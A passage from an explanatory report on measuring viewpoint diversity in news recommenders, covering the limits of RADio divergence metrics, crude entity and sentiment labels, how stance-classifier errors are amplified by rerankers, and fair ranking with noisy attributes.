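Other tests did not reproduce random selection's clear lead. *Informfully Recommenders* used the top 20 articles without rank weights and found a representation score of 0.301 for random selection on MIND, compared with 0.280 to 0.305 for three neural recommenders. On topic calibration, Vrijenhoek later found almost the same score for popular articles (0.665) as for random ones (0.662). Random selection still scored well above zero in every case, so a moderately high score is weak evidence that a recommender has broadened what people read.

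### More categories raise the score

The number of categories affects divergence even when nothing is random. If a pool is spread evenly over 20 political parties and each article represents one of them, a list of ten articles can include at most half the parties. The table gives each list's divergence from the pool, without rank weights or smoothing (a small adjustment RADio makes to avoid dividing by zero).

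| List of ten articles | Divergence from the pool |
|---|---|
| 10 parties, one article each | 0.56 |
| Random draw, about 8 parties on average | about 0.64 |
| 5 parties, two articles each | 0.74 |
| 1 party, ten articles | 0.92 |

The first list has the lowest divergence possible with ten articles, 0.31, and the square root of that is 0.56. A list that gives only one side of an evenly divided, two-sided debate has the same score, because it also covers half the pool. An editor who required a square root below 0.5 would reject every ten-article list in the 20-party case, although a list of 20 articles could score 0. Within this pool, a reranker that minimizes divergence would still find the best list of ten, but one that maximizes it would choose the list with a single party.

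The scores also depend on how finely a publisher labels its articles. MIND divides news into subcategories such as US news and politics, and sport into subcategories such as American football and baseball. Vrijenhoek and colleagues found an average calibration score of about 0.6 with categories and about 0.8 with subcategories, for the same recommendations and readers.

Splitting categories never lowers a Jensen-Shannon divergence. If someone has read only about football and receives only articles about baseball, the divergence is 0 when both are labeled "sports" and 1 when each sport has its own label. Finer labels may describe this reader's interests better, but they leave fewer articles in each category, which adds to the sampling error. Scores from two publishers with different labels therefore aren't comparable, even if both use the same formula.

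### Higher divergence without more variety

*Democratizing News Recommenders* shows how a high target can favor narrow lists. To score lists against the critical model, the researchers set a target of 1 for activation, representation and alternative voices, then averaged how close each list came to those targets. Because all three targets are 1, the score is the average of the three divergences.

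A simple baseline called History Average got the highest critical score of all the methods tested, 0.570. It averages the embeddings of everything a reader has read and retrieves the articles closest to that average, with no mechanism for diversity. Its lists had the lowest ILD in the comparison, 0.42, and the lowest score on the deliberative model, in which exposure to different viewpoints is valuable. The researchers suggest that the articles were generic enough to challenge the dominant narratives of individual articles. Another possible explanation is that the lists were narrow, since a list with only a few frames can differ greatly from a broad pool.

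*Informfully Recommenders* gives more direct evidence from news. It compares recommenders on EB-NeRD, a dataset from Ekstra Bladet, using software to label the political parties mentioned in each article. The table shows results for the neural recommender LSTUR, alone and with each of two rerankers. Greedy-KL builds a list to match a chosen mix of parties and tones. The dynamic reranker simulates a reader's clicks, here mostly on the top articles, and penalizes articles that share attributes with those clicked. Party ILD is essentially the share of article pairs with different party labels. Party Gini measures how unevenly the labels are distributed, with 0 meaning equal shares.

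| Selection on EB-NeRD | Representation | Party ILD | Party Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTUR alone | 0.372 | 0.343 | 0.874 |
| LSTUR with Greedy-KL | 0.546 | 0.789 | 0.250 |
| LSTUR with dynamic reranker | 0.731 | 0.344 | 0.853 |
| Random | 0.366 | 0.346 | 0.873 |

The dynamic reranker almost doubled the representation score, but the party labels in its lists were hardly more varied than before. Greedy-KL produced much more variety and a lower representation score. An editor who looked only for a higher representation score would choose the dynamic reranker.

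This is a measured mismatch between two scores on news, but it isn't a clear demonstration of a Goodhart effect because the dynamic reranker was not optimizing representation itself. Party labels are also only a rough guide to an article's viewpoints.

### A skewed pool can earn a perfect score

Aiming for low divergence rewards lists that reproduce any imbalance in the publisher's supply of articles. Suppose 90% of a publisher's articles about a policy support it. A list of nine supporting articles and one opposing article has a divergence of 0, a perfect score for an editor who wants representation to reflect the supply. A list with five of each has a divergence of 0.38. If all the articles support the policy, every possible list scores 0.

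Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics can't detect a reference that is already skewed. In their MIND test, the reference for activation, representation and alternative voices was the set of articles that MSN News had chosen to show each reader. Sport made up 31.5% of all articles in the training data but 11.6% of those shown, while lifestyle rose from 4.5% to 10.4%. A recommender that matched the articles shown would reproduce MSN's selection, including any political slant, which the topic shares don't measure.

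The pool can also change from one day to the next. News made up 31% of the articles shown in the training data but 23.3% in the validation data, which covers a single day, while sport rose from 11.6% to 16.3%. A reranker could have zero divergence from the pool in both datasets and still give readers quite different mixes.

A meaningless ranking can get a perfect score. Most MIND candidate sets contain no more than 20 articles. If the metric counts the whole list and ignores rank, the list and the pool contain the same articles. Divergence is then zero for activation, representation and alternative voices, however the recommender orders the articles.

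### Relevance floors, sampling baselines and outside targets

A relevance floor is the minimum relevance score an article needs before a reranker can choose it. In the tax reform example, a floor based on the subject would exclude the recipes, but high divergence would still not be a good target. Half of the remaining articles are for the reform and half are against it, so a balanced list scores 0 and a one-sided list scores 0.56. A reranker that maximizes divergence would still choose the one-sided list.

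If relevance scores are based on past clicks, the recipes might pass the floor for a keen cook while an article opposing the reform fails it. A minimum nDCG for the whole system is also a weak safeguard. In the MIND test, a threshold of 0.28 would have let random selection through and rejected the popular articles. A floor based on subject doesn't depend on clicks, but someone has to decide which articles belong to the debate.

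To account for the inflation from small samples, an evaluator can draw many random lists from the same pool, with the same length and rank weights as the recommender's lists, and compare their divergence with the recommender's. Vrijenhoek recommends comparing scores with those of a baseline algorithm because it is hard to say what a good divergence score would be.

On EB-NeRD, such a comparison would put LSTUR alone only 0.006 above random selection on representation, too little to suggest a meaningful difference. It would put the dynamic reranker 0.365 above random selection, but Greedy-KL only 0.180 above it. The baseline helps separate real differences from chance variation, but it doesn't show whether those differences give readers more variety. A strange baseline also needs checking before being subtracted. In the original RADio results, subtraction would put the neural recommenders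 about 0.12 to 0.14 below chance on representation, for reasons that remain unclear.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest comparing a publisher's recommendations with the output of competitors or state-funded media, or with official statistics such as the distribution of parties in government. With such an outside target, a list would no longer earn a perfect score just for copying the slant of the publisher's own article pool. However, competitors may share that slant, and a target based on parties in government would give no weight to opposition parties or to views that no party holds.

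The publisher also needs enough articles to meet the target. If the target is an even split and only three articles oppose the policy, the best list of ten splits seven to three, with a divergence of 0.17. No reranker can improve on that unless the publisher commissions or licenses more articles. Short lists remain a problem even with an outside target. If the target gives 20 parties equal shares, the best list of ten still scores 0.56.

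## Viewpoint scores built on names, parties and tone

A well-chosen target distribution is of little use if the labels have little to do with viewpoints. For MIND, Vrijenhoek and colleagues had to estimate opinions, speakers' backgrounds and emotional tone with software they call an enrichment pipeline. Three RADio metrics use these estimates. Representation relies on politicians' names, alternative voices relies on whether people lack a Wikipedia page, and activation relies on sentiment scores.

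### One article's path through the pipeline

The pipeline first downloads each article, because MIND supplies only the title, an abstract and a link. To measure complexity calibration and fragmentation, it then rates how hard the text is to read and groups articles about the same event. Next, the software library TextBlob scores the article's sentiment from -1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and another library, spaCy, finds the names of people, organizations and places. Finally, the pipeline looks up those names in Wikidata, a public database, to see which belong to politicians or parties.

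In an invented report about fuel duty, a minister from the governing party spends several paragraphs defending an increase, and a truck driver says it will ruin her. The last sentence mentions that an opposition politician once opened the depot where the minister spoke.

For representation, the article counts as naming both the governing party and the opposition, although the opposition politician states no view on fuel duty. The driver, the only person to argue against the increase, belongs to no party and so doesn't count. The software counts every politician an article names equally, whether the article quotes them, criticizes them or only notes that they were there.

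The name search can also fail. Vrijenhoek notes in *RADio-* that it might not identify Barack Obama in an article that calls him "President Obama". The pipeline accepts approximate matches, which should catch some variants but could also confuse a private citizen with a politician who has a similar name.

The alternative voices metric is meant to measure the presence of minority and marginalized groups, but the pipeline has no data on people's gender or ethnicity. It counts a person as a minority voice if it can't link the name to a Wikipedia page. The truck driver therefore qualifies whatever her background, and a lottery winner or a witness to a crime could too, while a famous campaigner for minority rights would count as a majority voice. If the software failed to match a president's name, the president could drop out of the representation score and also count as a minority voice.

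These cases are illustrations, not errors found in the data. Still, Vrijenhoek and colleagues call the rule "largely oversimplified" and say their paper could not settle such a complex question. The rule does pick out people who aren't famous, some of whom are rarely heard. But most MIND articles contain no one the pipeline counts as a minority voice, so a few wrong labels could noticeably change a list's score.

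For activation, the pipeline takes the absolute value of the sentiment score, so a furious article at -0.8 and a jubilant one at 0.8 both get 0.8. This suits the researchers' aim of measuring how neutral an article is, but an angry match report counts as activating, while a calm guide to joining a protest may not. Strong feelings can also cancel out if the score is an average over the text. An article that reports a heated argument, with equal space for a passage at 0.6 and one at -0.6, would average 0 and look neutral.

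Tone can also be a poor indicator of where articles stand on an issue. *Informfully Recommenders* used a newer sentiment model to label articles as positive or negative in NeMig, a German news collection about migration. In random lists of 20 articles, only about 7% of article pairs had different labels. This seems more likely to be because articles with opposing positions often have a similar tone than because nearly all the articles took the same position on migration.

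### A list with higher scores and no disagreement

The following invented example shows how all three scores can rise together. Suppose that in a publisher's supply of articles:

- 60% of mentions of politicians are of the governing party, 30% of the main opposition and 10% of small parties.
- 10% of the people named have no Wikipedia page.
- 20% of the articles have a strong tone, whether positive or negative.

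The first list has five articles about fuel duty, three in favor of an increase and two against. They name ten people, including three politicians from the governing party and two from the main opposition. One of the ten has no Wikipedia page. One article has a strong tone.

The second list has no political argument at all:

- an angry report on a cup defeat, which quotes a fan and notes that a small-party politician was in the crowd
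- a joyful interview with a lottery winner, who got her check from a small-party mayor
- a frightening account by a witness to a robbery near a small-party politician's office
- a glowing concert review that names a young singer and an opposition politician in the audience
- a tearful story about a rescued dog, whose owner thanks a governing-party politician who lives next door

Each article has a strong tone and names one politician and one person without a Wikipedia page. The table shows how far each list diverges from the supply, measured as the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence without rank weights.

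| Metric | Fuel duty debate | List without political argument |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Alternative voices | 0 | 0.38 |
| Activation | 0 | 0.78 |

An editor following the critical model wants high activation, more minority voices and more attention to rare viewpoints. The second list is better on all three by these labels, so checking the direction of each change wouldn't expose the problem.

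A relevance floor based on subject would exclude the second list. But the publisher could replace it with five angry articles that all oppose the fuel duty increase. The scores would be the same if three of them quoted small-party politicians, one quoted an opposition politician, one quoted a rebel from the governing party, and each also quoted a different truck driver without a Wikipedia page. Every article would be political and relevant, but readers would see only one side.

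In tests on news, a reranker can raise all three scores together. When *Informfully Recommenders* applied its dynamic reranker to the neural recommender LSTUR on NeMig, activation rose from 0.192 to 0.535, representation from 0.545 to 0.614 and alternative voices from 0.044 to 0.076. But the share of article pairs with different party labels rose only from 52% to 55%, and the share with different sentiment labels stayed at about 5%. The experiment did not test whether the articles disagreed with one another more after reranking.

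### Categories without distances

Even with perfect party labels, Vrijenhoek and colleagues' divergence formula would treat every pair of parties as equally different. The researchers acknowledge that two left-wing parties may be more alike than a far-left party and a far-right one.

Suppose the target gives equal shares to four parties, on the far left, center left, center right and far right. A list split evenly between the two left-wing parties has a divergence of 0.56 from this target. A list split evenly between the far left and the far right has the same divergence, although it covers a much wider political range.

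The earth mover's distance, a standard alternative, accounts for how close the parties are to each other. It measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to match the other. With the four parties evenly spaced on a line from 0 to 1, the all-left list is 0.33 from the target and the list of extremes is 0.17. But someone has to decide where each party belongs on the line, and a single line may not represent parties that agree on taxes and disagree on immigration.

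Numerical features have a similar problem because RADio sorts them into bins before comparing them. *RADio-* uses ten bins by default, and Vrijenhoek warns that the formula doesn't account for which bins are close together. With ten equal bins from 0 to 1, activation scores of 0.39 and 0.41 fall on either side of a boundary. If every article in the supply scored 0.39 and every article in the list scored 0.41, the divergence would be about 1, the maximum, even though no reader would notice the difference in tone.

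### No ground truth

It is also unclear how often the pipeline's labels are wrong. Vrijenhoek and colleagues had no set of reliably labeled articles to check the software against, so they could measure how the scores differed between recommenders but not how accurate the labels were.

Small errors can add up because the pipeline has to download the right text, find the name, match it to the right person and identify that person's party. If each step worked 90% of the time and errors were independent, all four would succeed only 66% of the time. The 90% is illustrative, as nobody has measured the real figure.

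On MIND, metrics that used simple data, such as topic labels, showed clear patterns across recommenders, while those that needed more elaborate processing did not. Noisy labels could explain this, but the recommenders might also have favored much the same politicians. Vrijenhoek and colleagues recommend having people evaluate the three metrics, with input from editorial teams.

### Newer datasets and software

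More recent datasets solve some of the practical problems. A review by van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) compares the four public news datasets that researchers use most to develop recommenders. Only EB-NeRD, from Ekstra Bladet, includes the full text of its articles, and it also comes with named entities and sentiment scores. The links to MIND's articles had stopped working by May 2025, so anyone starting with the public MIND dataset alone can't repeat the first step of the original pipeline.

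None of the four datasets labels the perspectives in its articles. They also contain limited political news. In MIND, about 30% of articles are news and 17% of those are in the politics subcategory, or about 5% of the total. Only 28,000 of EB-NeRD's 125,000 articles are in its news category. None of the four covers a major electoral event, and Ekstra Bladet chose its six weeks partly to avoid one. The datasets therefore can't be used to test how well party counts work during a campaign, when balance between parties may matter most.

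*Informfully Recommenders* improves the software by supporting English, German, Danish and Portuguese texts and by replacing TextBlob with a neural sentiment model that users can swap for another. It still finds politicians and parties with spaCy and Wikidata, then sorts them into governing parties, opposition parties, and others, such as independent or foreign parties. These categories are easy to apply across countries, but they group far-left and far-right opposition parties together. Users also have to update the list of governing parties after a change of government.

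Rerankers can control these labels almost perfectly. The default target for a list of 20 articles is three that mention only governing parties, three that mention only opposition parties, three that mention both, three that mention other parties and eight that mention none. In a list with that mix, 78.9% of article pairs have different party labels. The Greedy-KL reranker and the recommender from *D-RDW* both reached that figure on EB-NeRD, MIND and NeMig. But a list can meet this target even if its three opposition-only articles are all about the same party and no article disagrees with another.

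*Democratizing News Recommenders* calculates representation and alternative voices from the articles' frames instead of names, although it still uses sentiment for activation. This avoids the Wikipedia rule but changes what "alternative voices" means. The score now depends on how far the frames in a list differ from those in the reader's history, not on who is speaking, so a list could score highly without quoting anyone from a minority group.

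### Where simple features are useful

Simple features such as names, parties and tone are cheap to extract because TextBlob and spaCy are open-source and Wikidata is free. By contrast, van Drunen and Vrijenhoek say that there is no off-the-shelf software for detecting viewpoints, and that labeling enough articles by hand would be slow and expensive. Non-experts would probably also label them inconsistently, since people disagree about what diversity means.

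Simple features are also easy to inspect. An editor who finds a lottery winner counted as a minority voice can trace the mistake to a single rule and ask for a better one. In *RADio-*, Vrijenhoek prefers imperfect metrics that an organization fully understands to opaque ones such as off-the-shelf large language models. She argues that people can discuss, criticize and improve even a "stupid" metric. This only works if someone reads the articles behind the scores, because the scores in the fuel duty example don't show that anything is wrong.

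Another advantage of features like these is that people without technical training can discuss them. In her dissertation, Vrijenhoek describes four two-hour workshops at Ekstra Bladet in which technical, editorial and business staff designed metrics together, using the same basic structure as RADio.

Party counts can also be close to what a newsroom wants. *Informfully Recommenders* gives the example of editors who want two parties to get 50 mentions each, in line with journalistic principles or regulations on balance. Passing mentions are then a smaller problem, because the goal is equal visibility for the parties rather than a range of arguments. Spelling variants and failed matches would still matter, but the newsroom could check for them by manually counting mentions in a sample of articles.

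## Stance and frame classifiers whose errors get selected

Software can try to work out what an article argues instead of counting the politicians it names. A stance classifier labels an article's position on an issue, such as for or against a higher fuel duty, and a frame classifier labels its framing. With correct labels, a reranker could put both sides of a dispute in one list. But classifiers make mistakes, and a reranker that favors rare labels will pick a disproportionate share of the mislabeled articles.

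### Rare positions and false alarms

Suppose a pool has 1,000 articles about a policy, of which 950 support it and 50 oppose it. A stance classifier recognizes 80% of the opposing articles (its recall) and mislabels 10% of the supporting ones as opposing (its false-positive rate).

| True position | Labeled "opposed" | Labeled "in favor" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| In favor | 95 | 855 | 950 |
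| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The classifier labels 895 articles correctly, an accuracy of 89.5%. But only 40 of the 135 articles it labels "opposed" are opposed, so the precision of that label is 30%. A program that labeled every article "in favor" would be 95% accurate but would find no opposing articles.

On a test set with 500 articles from each side, the same classifier would correctly label 400 opposed articles and mislabel 50 supporting ones as opposed, for a precision of 89%. Its error rates are the same in the real pool, but its precision is lower there because there are many more supporting articles to mislabel.

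Now suppose a reranker builds lists of ten by choosing five articles with each label at random. All the articles cover the same topic and the labels split evenly, so a metric based on the labels gives every list a perfect score. On average, only 1.5 of the five articles labeled "opposed" oppose the policy, and in about one list in six, none do.

The same calculation applies to frame classifiers, which often have more categories. If each article has one of 15 frames, the average frame covers less than 7% of the pool. With 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, labels for a frame of that size would be correct about 36% of the time.

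### Relevance favors the mislabeled articles

A real reranker would take the articles with the highest relevance from the 135 labeled "opposed", rather than choosing at random, because all 135 add the same amount to the diversity score.

Suppose the reader prefers articles that support the policy. The recommender has learned this from past clicks and gives a high relevance score to 20% of the supporting articles but only 5% of the opposing ones. Among the articles labeled "opposed", 2 of the 40 correctly labeled ones and 19 of the 95 mislabeled ones therefore get high scores. Precision among these high-scoring articles is 2 in 21, or about 10%. If the reranker fills five places from these 21 at random, 57% of the lists will have no opposing article in those places.

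The classifier doesn't have to make more mistakes on relevant articles for this to happen. In the example, it mislabels supporting articles regardless of their relevance. But a high relevance score for this reader is itself a sign that an article supports the policy, whatever its label says. The ratio of correct to wrong labels among the relevant articles is the product of three factors:

$$\frac{50}{950}\times\frac{0.80}{0.10}\times\frac{0.05}{0.20}=\frac{2}{19}$$

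The factors are the ratio of opposing to supporting articles in the pool, the ratio of the classifier's recall to its false-positive rate, and the ratio of the shares that score as highly relevant.

If relevance doesn't depend on whether a label is right, the last factor is 1 and precision stays at 30%. This could happen if the recommender scores articles only by topic or overall popularity, or if the reader has no preference between the two sides. If the reader prefers opposing articles and the two shares are reversed, the last factor is 4 and precision rises to 63%. The reader who already agrees with the minority therefore gets the highest share of genuine minority articles among those labeled as such.

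The last factor can also be close to 1 if the recommender and the classifier make the same mistakes. For example, if certain words lead both programs to treat a supporting article as an opposing one, the recommender will give it a low score for a reader who prefers supporting articles. However, an article that defends the policy but quotes its critics at length may mislead only the classifier.

This result is derived rather than observed on a news site. In this example, a relevance floor based on clicks would admit the 19 mislabeled articles and exclude 38 of the 40 correctly labeled ones.

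### The optimizer's curse

Choosing articles by the classifier's own score, rather than by relevance, risks favoring those it scored too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that a person who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average. In one of its examples, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so the chosen option looks that much better than it is. With 100 such options, the average overestimate would be about 2.5.

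This is the regressional form of a Goodhart effect, and it also affects a reranker that chooses the articles with the highest opposition scores. However, the gap shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results, but this pattern held. A few fiercely critical articles in an otherwise supportive pool would therefore be easier to select correctly than a few mildly critical ones.

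The optimizer's curse comes from selecting on the noisy estimate itself, so it can affect every reader's list. In the relevance example, the recommender selects on a second score that happens to be higher for the mislabeled articles, and the effect depends on the reader's preferences.

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose adjusting estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what was known beforehand. In the 1,000-article example, 5% of the pool is opposed, so an "opposed" label should raise the probability that an article is opposed from 5% to only 30%.

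### Accuracy on unfamiliar topics

News recommenders need classifiers that work on new disputes, which have no labeled examples yet. *Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?* (Reuver, Verberne and colleagues, 2021) tested this by training language models on seven topics and evaluating them on an eighth. The data were 25,492 sentences from 400 internet texts, including news, about topics such as abortion, cloning and the minimum wage. Each sentence argued for the topic, argued against it or made no argument.

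Their version of BERT, a language model from Google, had an average F1 score of 0.617. F1 combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. The score varied widely by topic, with 0.69 for cloning but only 0.53 for abortion and gun control. On abortion, the model classified 33% of the "pro" sentences correctly and labeled 44% of them "con". A reranker that used these labels to promote "con" sentences would therefore have promoted many "pro" ones.

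In some errors, the model labeled a writer's view of something related to the topic as their view of the topic itself. For example, it classified a sentence about 87 people freed from death row after being proven innocent as support for the death penalty. Reuver and colleagues conclude that the model lacked the background knowledge these debates require.

These tests used single sentences and a model that is now old. *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test closer to news recommendation. It used 2,000 Korean analysis and opinion articles on 47 issues. Two trained annotators labeled each article as supportive, neutral or oppositional. The 1,001 test articles covered 23 issues that did not appear in the training data.

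With ordinary prompts, three commercial language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) labeled between 53% and 66% of the test articles correctly. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 35%. Lee and colleagues then had a smaller model label each article's headline, first paragraph, last paragraph and quotations, and gave those labels to the language model along with the article. This raised the best accuracy to 68%. With correct labels for those parts, the best model reached 84%, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in labeling the parts.

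News articles often express a position indirectly, through the choice of sources and quotations. One article in the dataset reports that animal rights groups welcomed South Korea's ban on dog meat, but also quotes a trade association's angry objection. The annotators judged the article supportive overall.

The mistakes also show why overall accuracy is a poor guide for a reranker. Of 323 supportive articles, a Gemini-based baseline labeled 128 neutral and 48 oppositional, so it got fewer than half right. It mislabeled about 15% of the supportive articles as oppositional, a higher false-positive rate than the 10% in the invented example. At that rate, about 141 of the example's 950 supporting articles would get the "opposed" label. The test set also had almost equal numbers of articles for the three positions, which makes precision look better than it would in a one-sided pool.

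Imperfect labels can still be useful. In a small simulation with ten readers, Lee and colleagues found that adding predicted stances to a reranker slightly increased the political variety of its lists.

### Recognizing the outlet instead of the position

Classifiers of political leaning sort articles into left, center and right. They don't identify an article's position on a particular issue, but developers can find labels for them more easily. AllSides, a US website that compares political coverage, has labeled thousands of articles individually.

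Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, trained BERT to label the political leaning of news articles, using 34,737 articles from 73 outlets. BERT labeled about 80% of the test articles correctly when its training data included other articles from the same outlets. When the researchers removed those outlets from the training data, accuracy on the same test articles fell to 37%, below the 42% that always guessing the most common leaning would have scored.

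The researchers suspected that BERT had learned to recognize outlets, because most articles share their outlet's leaning. When they trained it to identify which of 73 outlets had published an article, it was right about 80% of the time, even though they had removed explicit markers such as outlet and author names.

Training the model to group articles from different outlets by their leaning raised accuracy on unfamiliar outlets to 51%. Adding the biographies of each outlet's Twitter followers raised it to 72%. But using only the biographies gave 63%, so a large part of the final accuracy could come from knowing who follows the outlet.

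This shortcut fails when an article's leaning differs from its outlet's, as it did for 3.1% of articles in the AllSides data. A conservative column in a liberal newspaper is one example, and it may be exactly what that newspaper's readers would otherwise miss. The shortcut is even less useful for a recommender that draws on a single publisher, since a classifier that only recognizes the outlet will give every article the same label.

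Those results are from 2020, but recent prompts can build in the same shortcut. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) tried several prompts for labeling news with GPT models. One listed dozens of outlets with their usual leanings, and another told the model to consider the media organization if the article mentioned it. The researchers describe the model's performance on recent news as "moderate".

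A prompt can also direct a model's attention to vocabulary. The prompt in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) lists terms such as "estate tax" and "pro-choice" as signs of a left-leaning document, along with support for certain policies. Such words can be good clues, but a writer may use opponents' vocabulary to criticize them.

Newer models can match human ratings closely. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) compared five language models' partisanship ratings of 250 television news segments with average human ratings. R² was 0.82 to 0.84 for the three proprietary models and about 0.75 for the two open-weight models, where 1 would be perfect agreement. At an R² of 0.83, the typical error is about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the human ratings. That may be small enough for studying trends across many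 broadcasts, but a reranker that picks the most extreme scores will also pick some of the largest errors. Partisanship also differs from a position on an issue, since two conservative segments can disagree about tariffs.

*Integrating Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Capture Political Viewpoints* (Fadda, 2025) classifies individual claims rather than whole articles. Each claim records a statement, who made it, its topic, and where and when it appeared. Language models trained for the task then label the claim's viewpoint, using Wikidata descriptions of the people involved. Unlike a count of politicians' names, this method links the people in an article to what they say. But each claim still needs a correct label, and a recommendation list could score well on the variety of its claims even if every article dismisses the same side.

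### Fair rankings with guessed gender and race

The closest tests of reranking with unreliable labels come from research on ranking people rather than news. Fair-ranking algorithms aim to give groups such as women and ethnic minorities an adequate share of the top places. When people's gender or race isn't recorded, developers may guess it from names or photos.

*When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson, 2021) tested a fair-ranking algorithm that LinkedIn developed for its recruitment service. The study applied it to 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 equestrian athletes. For each group, it compared the algorithm's rankings using guessed gender and race with its rankings using more reliable labels. The reliable gender labels came from the people themselves, and the race labels came from crowd workers who looked at photos.

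Among the chess players, some software mislabeled highly rated men as women. Because these men counted toward women's share of the top places, the algorithm moved actual women up less than it should have. Women ended up with less exposure than in the original ranking, which made no attempt at fairness. One set of guesses also made the chess ranking less fair overall than the original. The usual measure of ranking quality barely changed in any of these tests, so it would not have revealed these problems.

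As in the relevance example, the ranking favors high-scoring people, so the places meant for an underrepresented group go first to high-scoring people whom the software has wrongly assigned to it. Small groups are especially vulnerable to this error. Among the startup founders, the software labeled five people as Hispanic men, and all five were White or Asian men.

Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, found a similar problem in simulations. They generated 500 items from two groups and ranked 25 of them, aiming for equal representation. The labels were wrong for 40% of the items labeled as minority and 10% of those labeled as majority. On a fairness scale from 0 to 1, algorithms that treated the labels as correct scored 0.68 or less when the target was close to equal representation, while ranking by usefulness alone scored 0.75.

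Their own method scored 0.81 while keeping at least 98% of the maximum usefulness. It uses the probability that each item belongs to a group to limit the expected number of items from each group in the top places.

In the 1,000-article example, 70% of the "opposed" labels are wrong, compared with about 1% of the "in favor" labels, a more uneven error than in the simulation. But bad labels don't always make reranking worse than doing nothing. In a test on chess players with guessed gender and race, all the fairness methods beat the ranking without a fairness rule. The algorithms that treated the labels as correct scored about 0.61, and Mehrotra and Vishnoi's method scored about 0.67.

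### Probabilities and abstention

A reranker can use probabilities instead of firm labels. The probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 30% of the articles given a 30% probability of being opposed really are opposed. With calibrated probabilities, each article labeled "opposed" in the 1,000-article example would count as 0.3 of an opposing article. A list of ten such articles would have only about three opposing articles on average, so the reranker would report that it can't reach an even split with these labels.

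However, a probability that is right for the whole pool can be wrong for the selected articles. In the example, 30% falls to 10% among the articles most relevant to a reader who prefers the majority position. A publisher would therefore need to check calibration on the articles that reach readers, and separately for each issue if performance varies as much as it did between cloning and abortion.

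Some classifiers are also badly calibrated to begin with. In Mehrotra and Vishnoi's test on chess players, the software gave some people a probability above 75% of being non-White men, but only 31% of them were. Mehrotra and Vishnoi's mathematical guarantees also assume that errors are independent, but a news classifier that misreads one article may misread every article that makes the same argument.

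Even if the classifier's probabilities are accurate, a reader could still get a one-sided list. If each of two articles has an even chance of being on either side, both will be on the same side half the time. Ghosh and colleagues note that fairness on average over many rankings doesn't guarantee that any particular ranking is fair.

An alternative is to rely less on labels. *Fairness in Ranking* (2024) adds random changes to a ranking and finds that this does well against two leading fair-ranking algorithms when group information is noisy. Random changes could bring in opposing articles that a classifier had missed, but they wouldn't favor those articles over others, so few would appear if only 5% of the pool were opposed.

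With abstention, the classifier labels an article only when it is confident, which should raise precision but reduce the number of opposing articles it finds. Ensembles combine several classifiers, for example by requiring them to agree. The table shows what each approach might do in the 1,000-article example. The last column is for the reader who prefers the majority position.

| Rule for labeling an article "opposed" | Correct | Wrong | Precision | Precision among the most relevant |
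|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10% |
| Stricter threshold, with 40% recall and 1% false positives | 20 | 9.5 | 68% | 34% |
| Two classifiers that agree, with independent errors | 32 | 9.5 | 77% | 46% |
| Two classifiers that agree, with identical errors | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10% |

These figures are illustrative and depend on the stricter classifier's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. Another drawback of a stricter threshold is that it excludes 30 of the 50 opposing articles. It may exclude the more unusual or carefully qualified arguments and keep the articles that use the most recognizable slogans.

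### Ensembles and human labels

An ensemble helps less the more often its members make the same mistakes. Reuver and colleagues trained a larger version of BERT ten times, and in five runs it labeled everything on one topic "no argument". The topic was different each time, so a vote among the runs would probably have corrected this error. But the confusion between sides on abortion showed up in an average over ten runs, which suggests a shared weakness that voting wouldn't remove.

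Combining models from different companies might help more, although they may share a slant. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025) cites research that found a similar, often left-leaning, bias in language models' outputs. If several models misread conservative arguments in the same way, their agreement is weak evidence that a label is right.

People can also check the articles that a reranker is most likely to choose. In the example, an editor would read the 135 articles labeled "opposed" instead of all 1,000. Each article needs only one check, however many readers later see it. This would remove most of the false positives but wouldn't recover the ten opposing articles that the classifier missed. Those are among the other 865 articles, so the editor would have to read about 87 to find one.

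A publisher that only wants to estimate the classifier's precision can check a sample, but it must draw the sample from the articles shown to readers. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines language-model labels with selected human labels to estimate the average political leaning of a collection. On 8,296 AllSides articles, it needed 483 human labels to reach a set level of statistical precision, compared with 566 for the best alternative. But a publisher can't tell from an accurate average for the whole collection how many of the selected articles are mislabeled.

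Editors should also judge each article before they see the software's label. Wang and colleagues asked 124 people to classify news articles by political leaning, then showed them GPT-4's label with a short or detailed explanation. People became more confident whether or not the label was reliable. The odds that they changed their answer were about three times as high with detailed explanations as with short ones. An editor who sees the label first might therefore approve the mistakes the check is meant to catch.

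## Rank discounts and assumptions about reader attention

A diversity score can misstate what readers see even when every article is labeled correctly, because the score depends on an assumption about how far down the list they look. RADio includes this assumption as a rank discount, a weight that decreases with position to reflect the reader's lower chance of seeing items further down. A reranker can then improve the score by moving a few articles into positions with high weights.

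### Two ways to weight a position

To find the share of a category $x$, such as a viewpoint, Vrijenhoek and colleagues add up the weights of the articles in that category and divide by the total weight of the list:

$$Q^*(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} w_{R_i}\,\mathbf{1}[i \in x]}{\sum_{i \in R} w_{R_i}}$$

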